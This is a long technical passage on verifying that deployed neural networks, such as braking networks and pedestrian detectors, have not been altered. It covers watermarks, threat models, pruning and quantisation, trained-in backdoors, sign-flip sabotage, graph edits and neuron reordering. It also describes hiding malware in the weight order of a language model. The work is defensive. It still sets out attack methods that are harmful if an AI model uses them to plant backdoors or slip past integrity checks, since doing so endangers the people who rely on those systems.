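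Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Yuan and colleagues that uses test inputs and is meant to reveal backdoors but ignore pruning and quantisation. The method searches for inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network alters the answer. It also tries to make the network respond to these inputs much as it responds to an ordinary image, which makes the answer steadier. A factor α balances these two aims and so determines how much change the mark tolerates. Gao and colleagues note that it is difficult to choose settings that separate harmless from malicious changes in different situations.

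Even if this separation were perfect, it would not show who approved a change. If a semi-fragile mark survives pruning, a pedestrian detector would still pass the check after a supplier pruned it without telling the manufacturer. Such a mark is suitable only if the responsible party has approved a range of operations in advance and has evidence that the network stays safe throughout that range.

Fragile marks avoid this problem, but authorised changes break them too, so the manufacturer has to create a new mark, or new test inputs, for each approved version. This is a modest burden, because each version needs new test results anyway.

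### Where the two tasks overlap

Ownership and integrity checks share many techniques. Both may use secret keys, marks hidden in the weights and special test inputs, and some ownership schemes also use cryptographic hashes.

An impostor can invent a key after a network has been trained. In the example with three weights, someone who wants to read a 0 instead of a 1 can present the row (−1, −1, −1), which gives a projection of −0.3 without changing the network. Yao and colleagues tried this on a larger scale by searching for a key that would produce a counterfeit mark from already marked networks, leaving the weights unchanged. Against Uchida's scheme, every bit of the counterfeit matched. A robust mark therefore doesn't establish authenticity on its own, and the owner also has to show that the key existed first. Stang and colleagues recommend publishing the key or its hash, with a trustworthy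 timestamp, before training begins.

Yao and colleagues calculate the mark from the secret key with a hash function, so that an impostor cannot choose a key and a mark to fit each other. Forged marks then matched in only about half of their bits, as random marks would. The scheme does not check integrity, because the hash is computed from the key and not from the network's weights.

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues retrained marked networks on a new task while embedding another party's mark at up to 1,000 times the original strength. At the highest strength, all the bits of their own mark still matched, but only 53.9% of the bits of Uchida's mark did. The newer scheme is therefore better evidence of ownership but worse at detecting alteration, since it gives no sign that someone has retrained the network and embedded another mark.

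A single mark can both identify a network and reveal tampering if nobody has a reason to attack the identification. Gao and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Lao and colleagues that adjusts each customer's copy so that it gives its own pattern of answers to certain test inputs. The pattern identifies the copy and changes if someone tampers with the network. A hospital could use it to confirm that it has received its own copy unaltered, but it would be little use against a thief, who could destroy the pattern with a small modification. Gao and colleagues add that the patterns may be confused with one another when there are many users.

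### The MPAI specification

In May 2026, the standards organisation MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) published version 1.0 of *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*. The specification uses "traceability" to cover both identifying the parties that provide and receive a network and verifying that the network is "not compromised". A modified network still counts as not compromised if it remains fit for its intended use. This is close to integrity with authorised changes, but a safety case needs changes to be approved, and even a network with a backdoor can seem fit for use.

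The specification evaluates three methods:

- No-Constraint Traceability uses a secret list of positions in the network. The verifier either records the weights at these positions or replaces them with marked values, and later checks how strongly the values found there correlate with the recorded ones.
- Regularization Term Watermarking is Uchida's scheme.
- Trigger-Based Watermarking trains the network to give prearranged answers to images that have nothing to do with its task. In MPAI's example, the marked network labels such an image "truck" with 97% confidence, and an unmarked one labels it "frog" with 10%.

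The trigger images resemble the sensitive samples that integrity checks use, but the network's answers to them have to be as stable as possible, which explains the 97%. A sensitive sample works best when two answers are nearly tied, so that a small shift in the weights changes the network's answer. Trigger images also give the network a backdoor, even if a benign one, and testers need to know about it when they approve the network.

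MPAI measures how much each method affects the network's performance, how much computation it needs and how well the mark survives added noise, retraining, quantisation, pruning and overwriting. It does not measure how small a change a method can detect. The results therefore help someone choose an ownership mark, but a safety engineer can learn from them mainly which changes the marks do not reveal.

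After 90% of the weights were pruned, Uchida's mark had no bit errors in either of the two image classifiers tested. In one of them, the classification error had risen by 763%, assuming that MPAI's figures are percentages. An error rate of about 10% would have become nearly 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. This network still has "algorithmic integrity" under MPAI's definition, which requires only that the mark extracted from the modified network be equivalent to the original mark. A buyer who finds the term in a supplier's documents could easily think it describes the network rather than the mark.

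The trigger-based mark failed in one of the classifiers, but too late to give useful warning of the damage. At 20% pruning, the network's error had risen by 16%, yet it still gave the prearranged answer to 95% of the trigger images. At 50% pruning, it gave that answer to only 30%, below the 40% that MPAI requires for a successful detection. By then its error had risen by 161%, and ordinary tests would have revealed the damage.

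Watermarking can also change the network before anyone attacks it. When MPAI replaced 512 weights in a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the network's accuracy score changed by 8.7%. The specification gives the size of this change but not its direction.

MPAI excludes cryptographic tools from the specification, while acknowledging that watermarking systems may use them. A manufacturer who follows the specification therefore has to arrange hashes or signatures separately. The secret list of positions could support a simple integrity check if the verifier required an exact match instead of a correlation. Retraining the whole network would almost certainly change at least one of the listed weights. But with 512 positions in a network of 10 million weights, the check would detect a change to one randomly chosen weight in only about one case in 20,000. An attacker would have to alter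 about 13,500 random weights before detection became more likely than not.

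## Who can alter a network, and what can they change?

A manufacturer choosing an integrity check has to decide which alterations the check should detect. Security engineers start from a threat model, which describes what attackers can access, what they know and what they want. Someone who can write to one car's memory card poses a different threat from a supplier who trains the network for the whole fleet.

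Some alterations come from people who mean no harm. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) define an attack as any action on a deployed network's weights by someone other than its creator or operator. Under this definition, an outside technician who installs a smaller copy to free up memory is an attacker, but a hospital that retrains the network in its own scanner is not, because it is the operator. The hospital's scanner still no longer runs the approved version, so in safety-critical work, permission has to come from whoever is responsible for the approval.

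### Where attackers have access

A supplier who trains a network on a manufacturer's behalf can alter it before anyone approves it or records its hash. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who specifies the network's structure, receives the trained weights and accepts them if they are accurate enough on private test images. The trainer can produce the weights in any way, including setting them by hand.

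Manufacturers may also start from a network in a public repository. Gu and colleagues examined one, the Caffe Model Zoo, which then listed 39 models. An attacker could have edited the list to point to a different file, broken into a server that hosted the weights, or replaced a file during an unencrypted download. The repository's download script checked hashes, but 22 of the linked model pages gave none. For one popular model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspect that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker replacing the file would have caused the same mismatch.

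After approval, an attacker who takes over the update server can reach every car in the fleet. If the cars verify signatures, the attacker also needs the private key or help from someone who can use it. An attacker who can write to a device's storage, such as a workshop technician or the author of malicious software, may reach only that device but can bypass the update server.

Gao and colleagues include malicious cloud providers among possible attackers. A provider that hosts a network can change its weights, graph and preprocessing. Insiders at the manufacturer can be harder still to guard against, because an employee who prepares the release can alter the network and have the altered version approved.

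### What attackers know and want

Attackers can compromise a network without full access to its data. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, disabled networks without using any training data or running the networks first. In Gu and colleagues' attack, the malicious trainer never sees the customer's test images. Keeping data secret therefore gives a manufacturer little protection. Whether attackers know how the integrity check works matters more.

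An attacker's aim affects how visible the alteration is. A saboteur who wants the network to fail in general causes errors that ordinary monitoring has a good chance of catching. An attacker who wants one particular error, such as failing to recognise one person, leaves nearly all of the network's other behaviour intact. A backdoor is even more selective, because the error appears only when the trigger is present.

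Other attackers want to save money. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 103 megabytes at 32 bits each and 26 megabytes at 8 bits. A cloud provider could run the 8-bit version while charging for the approved 32-bit one. The provider would want to keep the answers similar, so customers may not notice until they submit an input on which the two versions differ.

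### Pruning

Engineers often prune the smallest weights, which in the first layer of the braking network are 1 and −1. Setting both to zero gives

h₁ = ReLU(2·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3·x₁)

score = 2·h₁ − 1·h₂

For the input (1, 1), the hidden values are now 2 and 3, so the score falls from 4 to 1 and the car still brakes. For (1, 0.5), the score falls from 1.5 to −1 and the car drives on. When neither input is negative, the pruned score is 4·x₂ − 3·x₁, so the car brakes only when x₂ is more than three quarters of x₁, up from one fifth before pruning.

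Larger networks have more redundant weights, but heavy pruning can remove whole abilities. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, tested this on a small simulated car. They compressed the network that turns an estimate of the car's surroundings into speed and steering commands. The five test tasks were following a lane on a small loop, following a lane on a larger loop, avoiding pedestrians crossing the road, stopping at a sign before driving on, and handling pedestrians and the sign together.

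Removing whole neurons cut the network from 73,986 parameters to 6,210, a 91.6% reduction, and the pruned network failed all five tasks. The researchers then trained it to imitate the original. It relearned all five tasks when the training examples covered all five, but only some when the examples covered fewer.

Irfan and colleagues also found that a compressed network could drive worse than the original even when its commands stayed within their numerical tolerance of the original's. A small steering error changes the car's next input, which leads to another error. Comparing outputs on recorded inputs can therefore miss a decline in performance that appears as soon as the network drives the car. The car's top speed was only 0.4 metres per second and the pruning was drastic, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much pruning a real car would tolerate.

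Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used four methods to prune networks that read chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, removing up to 95% of the weights. Performance generally declined earlier and more on rarer conditions than on common ones, although the strength of this pattern depended on the method.

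An overall score can hide such losses. The X-ray collection has 21,081 test images, and its rarest test condition appears in 55 of them. If a pruned network missed all 55 and otherwise did as well as before, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.26 percentage points. A clinic that relied on overall accuracy alone might accept the pruned network without learning that it could no longer find the condition. Heavy pruning also changed which parts of an image the network appeared to rely on, so it could mislead a doctor who uses highlighted regions to check the network's answers.

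### Quantisation

A common method of 8-bit quantisation divides the largest absolute weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size s. It then stores each weight w as a whole number q, and the network calculates with q·s:

q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

The largest weight in the braking network's first layer is 3, so the step size s is about 0.0236. The weight 1 rounds to 42 steps, or 0.992, and the weight 2 rounds to 85 steps, or 2.008. If the outgoing weights stay the same, the car brakes when x₂ exceeds 0.203 times x₁, instead of 0.2. With 4-bit weights, which allow only seven steps in each direction, the threshold rises to 0.25.

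Engineers also have to choose a range for the intermediate results, a step called calibration. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a network that finds people in images from small aircraft. Its detection score was 0.702 before quantisation. An 8-bit version with suitable calibration scored 0.694, and another with the software library's default calibration scored 0.361. Both 8-bit versions had the same weights, so checking only the weights would not have distinguished them.

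Small changes in average accuracy can conceal many changed answers. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found that quantising language models changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. The two kinds of change largely cancel out. If 70 of 1,000 answers become wrong and 55 become right, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, although 125 answers have changed. The 70 new errors matter for a safety case even if 55 old ones have been corrected.

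*UniComp* (2026) compared 17 compressed language models and found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between how much general performance they retained and their safety scores. The safety scores do not measure physical danger, so the result applies only loosely to cars and scanners. It is still a reason to test safety separately from general performance.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, which can change every weight. The approved braking network has a score of 0.5 at (1, 0.3) and brakes. Suppose someone wants it to drive on instead. In a simple training step, the software calculates how strongly each weight affects this score and subtracts 0.05 times that effect from the weight. The incoming weights become (0.9, 1.97) and (3.05, −0.985), and the outgoing weights become 1.92 and −1.135.

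The score at (1, 0.3) is now −0.26, so the car drives on as intended. But the new weights apply to every input, and the car now brakes only when x₂ exceeds about 0.35 times x₁. If the example was mislabelled, one step has spread the mistake to inputs that nobody examined. Fine-tuning on good examples can improve a network, but it also changes earlier decisions on other inputs.

Le Merrer and Trédan fine-tuned a classifier of handwritten digits on 300 images, and its accuracy fell from 99.32% to 97.99%. An operator who follows CISA's advice to keep refining models with new data therefore can't assume that each refinement will improve the model.

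### Backdoors

An attacker can put a backdoor in a network by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer. The network's structure need not change, because training finds weights that perform the normal task and also recognise the trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers.

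The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, the three backdoored versions had average accuracies of 87.1%, 89.3% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. A customer who required 87% accuracy on ordinary signs would have accepted all three. The researchers put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

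Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs, slightly better than a network that had started from clean weights, but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by just 2.5 percentage points. A manufacturer who adapts a downloaded network may therefore keep its backdoor.

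*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) puts a backdoor into a more recent kind of driving system. One network predicts the next four video frames from the previous four, and a second network plans the car's path using the first network's internal representation of that future. In 5% of the training clips, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames but not into the next four, so the first network learned that such riders disappear. The researchers trained the second network only on clean examples.

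When the rider was visible in all four earlier frames, the backdoored system erased the rider from its prediction and planned to drive on in 86.2% of cases. The clean system, trained without the poisoned clips, did so in 12.5%. On ordinary scenes, the backdoored system's planned paths had a slightly smaller error than the clean system's (33.8 compared with 37.2), so a buyer who compared them only on those scenes might have preferred the backdoored one.

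The backdoor also responded to inputs other than its intended trigger. A rider in blue set it off in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so tests with many ordinary cyclists might have revealed the problem. Shuai and colleagues showed that the error can pass from one network to the next, but they tested only one driving system and one trigger. They also evaluated planned paths without letting the system drive, so they did not measure how often the error would cause a collision.

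### Editing a few weights

An attacker who can write to the model file can change the network's behavior without training anything. If someone changes the braking network's first outgoing weight from 2 to −2, the score can never be positive for non-negative readings, so the car never brakes.

A few weights in a large network can matter much more than most others. Galil and colleagues found that changing the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights did not consistently reduce accuracy in many of the 48 image classifiers they tested. But changing the signs of two selected weights in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy by 99.8%. One or two sign changes also severely impaired networks that locate objects in images.

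A network this badly damaged would fail almost any functional test. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) made a much less noticeable change to a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They altered only the weights of the last layer, using a few photographs of the target and no further training. For each of ten celebrities, the network then failed to match two photographs of that person in 97% to 98% of cases. Its accuracy for other people usually fell by less than 0.05%.

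The target needs no sticker or special clothing, so looking for a trigger would not find this alteration. Zehavi and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish the altered network as a fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning also often changes only the last layer. Galil and colleagues propose protecting the small share of weights whose signs matter most. This protection makes catastrophic sabotage harder, but a check limited to those weights could miss a subtle change elsewhere.

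### Changing the graph or the preprocessing

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that someone can add hidden behaviour to a network by changing its computation graph without changing its learned weights, so checking only the weights is not enough.

Engineers also change graphs for legitimate reasons, often with an optimiser, a program that rewrites a graph so that it runs faster. Schulz and colleagues cite a study by Louloudakis and Rajan, who tested an optimiser for ONNX files on more than 500 models. About 9.2% of the optimisations crashed or produced invalid models, and nearly 30% of the classification networks had a different accuracy afterwards.

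Preprocessing can lie outside the model file. Suppose the car's ordinary software passes both sensor readings to the braking network unchanged, and someone edits it to halve the second one. The score becomes 2.5·x₂ − x₁, and the car brakes only when x₂ exceeds 0.4 times x₁. The model file has not changed, so even a hash of the whole file would still match.

### When is compression tampering?

Accuracy does not distinguish malicious changes to a network from legitimate engineering changes. In Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments, pruning reduced the digit classifier's accuracy from 99.32% to 98.29%, and 8-bit quantisation reduced it to 99.28%. Putting a backdoor into a different digit classifier reduced accuracy by less than the pruning did, from 93.97% to 93.40% with one method and to 93.69% with another.

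*Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) describes compression as ordinary engineering in a system that uses one network to find speed-limit signs and another to read them. The developers pruned the first network and reduced it to 8-bit numbers, the lowest precision its processors support. The second network uses 4-bit weights. Once the responsible party has tested and approved these compressed networks, replacing them with the larger originals would be an unauthorised change.

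A workshop could compress a network with the same tool and settings as the manufacturer and produce an identical file. If the manufacturer has tested and approved that file, a car that uses it is running an approved network. If not, the workshop has tampered with the car, even if the compressed network happens to be safe.

The effect of 8-bit quantisation depends on the settings and on earlier steps, so approving the method in general is not enough, and the final file needs its own tests. In Irfan and colleagues' experiment, quantising the original driving network to 8-bit integers preserved all five abilities. After pruning and retraining, the same quantisation made the network fail some of the tasks in which the car had to stop and then drive on, whereas 16-bit numbers preserved them.

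Compression can also activate an attack. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on pruned intrusion-detection networks, refers to earlier research on backdoors that activate after quantisation or pruning. Testers who examine only the uncompressed network could miss such a backdoor even if they tried the right trigger.

The table below also includes two alterations that involve neither training nor compression. One is reordering or rescaling neurons, which leaves the outputs essentially unchanged. The other is flipping bits in a running device's memory. In the table, "stored bytes" means the model file unless otherwise noted.

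| Alteration | Does behaviour change? | Do stored bytes change? | What access does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Often, and rare cases tend to suffer first | Yes | Write access to the file, or control of the compression step |
| Quantisation | Usually a little, but severely with poor settings | Yes, for nearly every weight | Write access to the file, or control of the compression step |
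| Fine-tuning | Yes, possibly for any input | Yes | Write access to the file, and training examples |
| Backdoor trained in before approval | Mainly when the trigger is present | No, because the approved file already contains it | Influence over the training data or the training |
| Backdoor added after approval | Mainly when the trigger is present | Yes | Write access to the file |
| Editing a few weights | Anything from no visible effect to total failure | Yes, sometimes by only a bit or two | Write access to the file, but no training data |
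| Changing the graph | It can, either always or only with a trigger | Yes, but the learned weights can stay the same | Write access to the file |
| Changing the preprocessing | Yes, if it changes what the network receives | Not necessarily in the model file, but in the device's software or settings | Write access to that software or those settings |
| Reordering or rescaling neurons | No, apart from rounding | Yes | Write access to the file |
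| Flipping bits in memory | Depends on the bit | Not in the file, only in the copy in memory | A way to write to or disturb the device's memory |

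## What does rearranging neurons do to an integrity check?

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer changes most of the bytes in a model file but not the network's answers, as long as each neuron keeps its connections.

### Why the output stays the same

Let the table W₁ hold the incoming weights of a hidden layer, with one row per neuron, and let W₂ hold the outgoing weights, with one column per neuron. If φ is the activation function (such as ReLU), the output for an input x is

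y = W₂·φ(W₁·x)

To reorder the neurons, someone multiplies W₁ by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. The next layer now receives its inputs in a different order, so its weights have to move too, and W₂·Pᵀ replaces W₂. (Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the reordering.) The output becomes

W₂·Pᵀ·φ(P·W₁·x) = W₂·Pᵀ·P·φ(W₁·x) = W₂·φ(W₁·x)

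The first step works because φ acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after applying φ gives the same result. In the second step, Pᵀ and P cancel. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) gives this derivation and extends it to complete language models.

In the braking network, swapping the two hidden neurons turns the stored list 1, 2, 3, −1, 2, −1 (incoming weights first) into 3, −1, 1, 2, −1, 2. All six positions now hold a different number, so the file has a different hash. For the input (1, 1), the hidden values change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, but the score is still −1·2 + 2·3 = 4.

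The outgoing weights have to move with the neurons. If someone swaps only the incoming weights, the score for (1, 0) rises from −1 to 5 and the car brakes for no reason. For (0, 1), the score falls from 4 to −2 and the car drives on when it should brake. The resulting file contains the same six numbers as the approved one, so a check that ignored their order altogether would accept it.

### What each check notices

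A hash check flags a correctly reordered network, even though the change is harmless. A black-box check normally detects no change. It may detect small differences on real hardware, because chips round intermediate sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

To measure this effect, Wood and Stringer reordered the neurons in language models and compared each model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) with the original's at each position in 500 sentences. With 16-bit numbers, two smaller models agreed with their originals at just under 99% of positions, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B agreed at about 97%. With 32-bit numbers, agreement for one of the smaller models rose to 100%. A black-box check that requires identical answers at low precision could therefore raise a false alarm.

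Reordering can also make an ownership watermark unreadable. Suppose the maker of the braking network reads a one-bit mark by projecting the six stored weights onto the secret row (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1). The projection is 6 for the approved file, which is read as a 1, and −4 for the reordered file, which is read as a 0. The reordered file still contains all the weights that carried the mark, but the verifier multiplies them by the wrong numbers.

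*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ownership schemes, including Uchida's, against a combination of reordering neurons, rescaling them and adding dummy ones. The networks stayed as accurate as before, but in one network the match with Uchida's mark fell from 100% to between 45% and 61%, roughly what a network without the mark would score.

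### Putting the neurons back in order

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) asked whether a verifier can undo an unknown permutation, a step they call re-synchronisation, even if someone has also altered the weights. Several obvious methods failed.

They first ranked the neurons in a layer by the total size of their weights. In the image classifier VGG-16, the smallest gap between two neurons' totals was only about 0.00001, so slight changes to the weights reshuffled the ranking. Even quantisation too mild to reduce the classifier's accuracy changed the order.

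The next method was to find an input to which every neuron in the layer responds with a different strength. After extra training equal to 1% of the original, this put only 10% of the neurons back in their places. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, had used a set of inputs and compared the neurons' patterns of response, but according to De Sousa Trias and colleagues, that method never recovered the complete order. Giving each neuron its own input worked, but the stored inputs and the software to use them took up more space than the network.

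Responses are unreliable because neurons with unrelated weights can respond alike. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 while their weights had a similarity of −0.02. They therefore compared the weights directly:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ + …) / (|a|·|b|)

Here a and b are the incoming weights of two neurons, and |a| is the norm of a, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. *HufuNet* (2021), an ownership scheme, had already used this measure to restore the order of a network's channels after fine-tuning. The algorithm in *Find the Lady* needs a copy of the approved network and works through the layers from input to output:

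1. Calculate the similarity between every neuron in the approved layer and every neuron in the received layer.
2. Pair each approved neuron with the received neuron most similar to it.
3. Move the received neurons into the approved order, and rearrange the next layer's inputs to match.
4. Go on to the next layer, whose inputs are now in the right order for comparison.

Step 2 can pair two approved neurons with the same received neuron, so a verifier should also check that the pairing is one-to-one.

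In the reordered braking network, the approved neuron (1, 2) has a similarity of 1 with its copy and 0.14 with (3, −1), so the algorithm finds the copy easily. It would also match both neurons to their originals after the fine-tuning described earlier, because their similarities stay above 0.999, even though the car no longer brakes at (1, 0.3).

### Results on nine networks

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested the method on nine network designs for image classification, street-scene labelling, object detection and video compression. They permuted the neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network, then modified the network by adding random noise, fine-tuning, quantising or pruning. After fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time, the method returned every neuron to its original position in all nine networks.

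The table gives the share of neurons that the method returned to their original positions, followed by the network's error. For ResNet-50, the error is the share of images classified wrongly. For the other two networks, it is 100% minus a standard accuracy score.

| Alteration | ResNet-50 (classifies images) | DeepLab-v3 (labels street scenes) | YOLO-v5n (detects objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation only | 100%, error 23.9% | 100%, error 32.3% | 100%, error 48.7% |
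| Noise with twice the spread of the layer's weights | 99.6%, error 27.7% | 100%, error 32.8% | 57.7%, error 82.1% |
| Noise with ten times their spread | 12.9%, error 92.7% | 12.9%, error 39.7% | 5.5%, error 99.2% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 100%, error 99.9% | 100%, error 47.3% | 85.5%, error 100% |
| Pruning 95% of the layer | 97.6%, error 28.4% | 100%, error 33.8% | 51.8%, error 51.1% |

The researchers expected a network to become useless before its neurons became unrecognisable. This was true of many of the networks but not of YOLO-v5n, the one most like a pedestrian detector. When they pruned 91% of its permuted layer, its error rose only from 48.7% to 50%, but the method returned just two thirds of the neurons to their original positions. DeepLab-v3 also kept much of its accuracy under the strongest noise, although the method could place only about one neuron in eight.

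For an integrity check, these failures matter less than some of the successes. A pruned or noisy network is not the approved version, so an alarm is correct even if the verifier cannot restore the neurons' original order. The 4-bit version of ResNet-50 is more worrying, because the method recognised all its permuted neurons even though its accuracy across a thousand classes was at chance level. A verifier who took successful matching as a sign of integrity would have approved it.

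### Rescaling a neuron

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of weights, so multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number leaves their similarity to the originals at exactly 1. De Sousa Trias and colleagues used this weakness to alter an object detector. In their example image, the altered network misses a pedestrian that the original marks, although every neuron still has a similarity of 1 with its original. They do not report how often the altered detector missed people.

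They also calculated how far such a change shifts a neuron's output. Suppose that the weighted sum inside the neuron follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that someone multiplies the incoming weights by s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then

D = ln(s) + 1/(2s²) − 1/2

This is zero only if s = 1. Halving the weights gives 0.81, and dividing them by ten gives 47.2.

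In the braking network, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 0.1 changes them to (0.1, 0.2). For the input (1, 1), this neuron's value falls from 3 to 0.3, and the score becomes 2·0.3 − 1·2 = −1.4. The car drives on, and it now brakes only if x₂ is more than twice x₁.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues recommend comparing the norms of the neurons as well. The norm of the first neuron has fallen from 2.24 to 0.22, so this check detects the change. If a neuron's weights match the approved ones in both direction and norm, they are identical.

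However, someone can compensate for the smaller incoming weights by multiplying the outgoing weight by 10. The score for (1, 1) is then 20·0.3 − 1·2 = 4, and the network behaves as approved for every input. This works because dividing ReLU's input by 10 also divides its output by 10. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists several activation functions with this property. Many transformers use a smoother function called GELU. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds that, with GELU, only reordering the neurons leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

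A norm check therefore also flags some harmless changes, and correcting them can damage the network. De Sousa Trias and colleagues suggest that a verifier can both detect and correct an altered norm. If the verifier restored the incoming weights to (1, 2) in the compensated network but left the outgoing weight at 20, the score for (1, 1) would rise to 58. The car would then brake for any positive readings.

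Another way to handle rescaling is to convert both networks to a standard form before comparing them. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) divides each neuron's incoming weights by their norm and then sorts the neurons. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by the same norm keeps the network's behaviour unchanged. The first neuron of the approved braking network becomes (0.447, 0.894) with an outgoing weight of 4.472. The compensated version gives the same numbers, while the harmful version gives an outgoing weight of 0.447. The division introduces rounding errors, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. Sorting by size also brings back the problem of near-ties.

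A verifier also has to compare the output layer, because the published algorithm compares neurons in every layer except the last, where it only rearranges the inputs. The earlier edit that stopped the car from ever braking changed only an outgoing weight, so both hidden neurons would still match perfectly in direction and norm.

### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind language models and some image classifiers, allow more harmless changes than the braking network does. Their attention layers contain units called heads, which determine how strongly one part of the input influences another. Each head has a table of query weights, W_Q, and a table of key weights, W_K, but only their product affects the result. If each table held a single number, 2 and 3 would give the same product as 4 and 1.5. In a full-sized head, anyone can choose an invertible matrix G and make the same kind of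 trade:

(W_Q·G)·(W_K·(G⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·G·G⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists these changes for a complete language model. Besides making offsetting changes to queries and keys, an engineer can reorder whole attention heads, the neurons within a layer, and the features that pass from one block of layers to the next. The features need the same new order throughout the network. The list is incomplete, since normalisation layers also allow rescaling.

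Cosine matching cannot undo a general matrix G, because G can blend the columns of a table so that no column in the altered network corresponds to a single column in the approved one. *SELF* (2025) describes both reordering and blending as ways to defeat a direct comparison of weights. A verifier with the approved version could compare the products W_Q·W_Kᵀ instead. Many language models rotate their queries and keys to encode word positions, which limits the choice of G. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives a form of G that still works, which only rotates and scales pairs of coordinates.

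Some reorderings within an attention layer change its output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested all 40,320 ways of jointly reordering the coordinates of two heads with four coordinates each. Only 1,152 preserved the output, the ones that kept each head's coordinates together. A tolerant check for transformers must therefore be specific to the architecture, and an error in its rules could make it accept a harmful change.

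Wolanowsky and colleagues also trained networks to detect fine-tuning from the weights of small language models and to locate the altered weights. The networks are built so that the harmless changes in the catalogue don't affect their output. They located altered weights with half the error of earlier methods of this kind. This could help an auditor who has no approved copy of the model, but a manufacturer who has one can find the altered weights without a trained detector.

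### When is tolerance worth having?

The owner of a stolen network needs a check that still works after neurons are reordered, because a thief can easily reorder them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), on tracing the origin of language models, treats this as an important requirement. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) presents an ownership mark that researchers could still detect in every test after randomly reordering the filters carrying it.

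A safety operator has no such need, because the manufacturer chose one order when it approved the network, and a device can reject any other order and reload the approved file. An unexpected order also means a person or tool has rewritten the file without approval, which is worth knowing even if the network behaves as before.

The order of the neurons can also hide data. A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders, enough to encode about log₂(n!) bits. The order of the braking network's two neurons can store one bit. Wood and Stringer hid an animated image of 703,718 bytes in the order of a language model's weights and recovered it perfectly. An attacker could hide malicious software the same way, though a separate program on the device would have to extract and run it. A check that tolerates reordering would accept such a file, but anyone with the approved copy could detect the new order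 by comparing the two files directly.

Wood and Stringer recommend randomly reordering the neurons in any model from an untrusted source, which destroys the hidden data. A manufacturer should do this before testing and approval, since doing it later would change the approved file.

Tolerance could still be useful when other companies convert a network for their own chips and their tools reorder the neurons. If the manufacturer can test and approve each converted file, it can record that file's hash and needs no tolerance. If it can't, and reordering is the only change it wants to allow, the checker can sort the neurons by a fixed rule before hashing the weights. In a simple chain of layers, every harmless reordering then gives the same hash, while changing any weight gives a different one.

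Re-synchronisation is also useful after a hash check has failed. An investigator can put the neurons back in order and compare the weights with the originals. If every weight matches, including those in the output layer, the network's function is the same apart from rounding. If not, the comparison shows which weights differ. Without re-synchronisation, nearly every weight in a reordered network would appear to have changed, and a single sabotaged weight would be hard to find.

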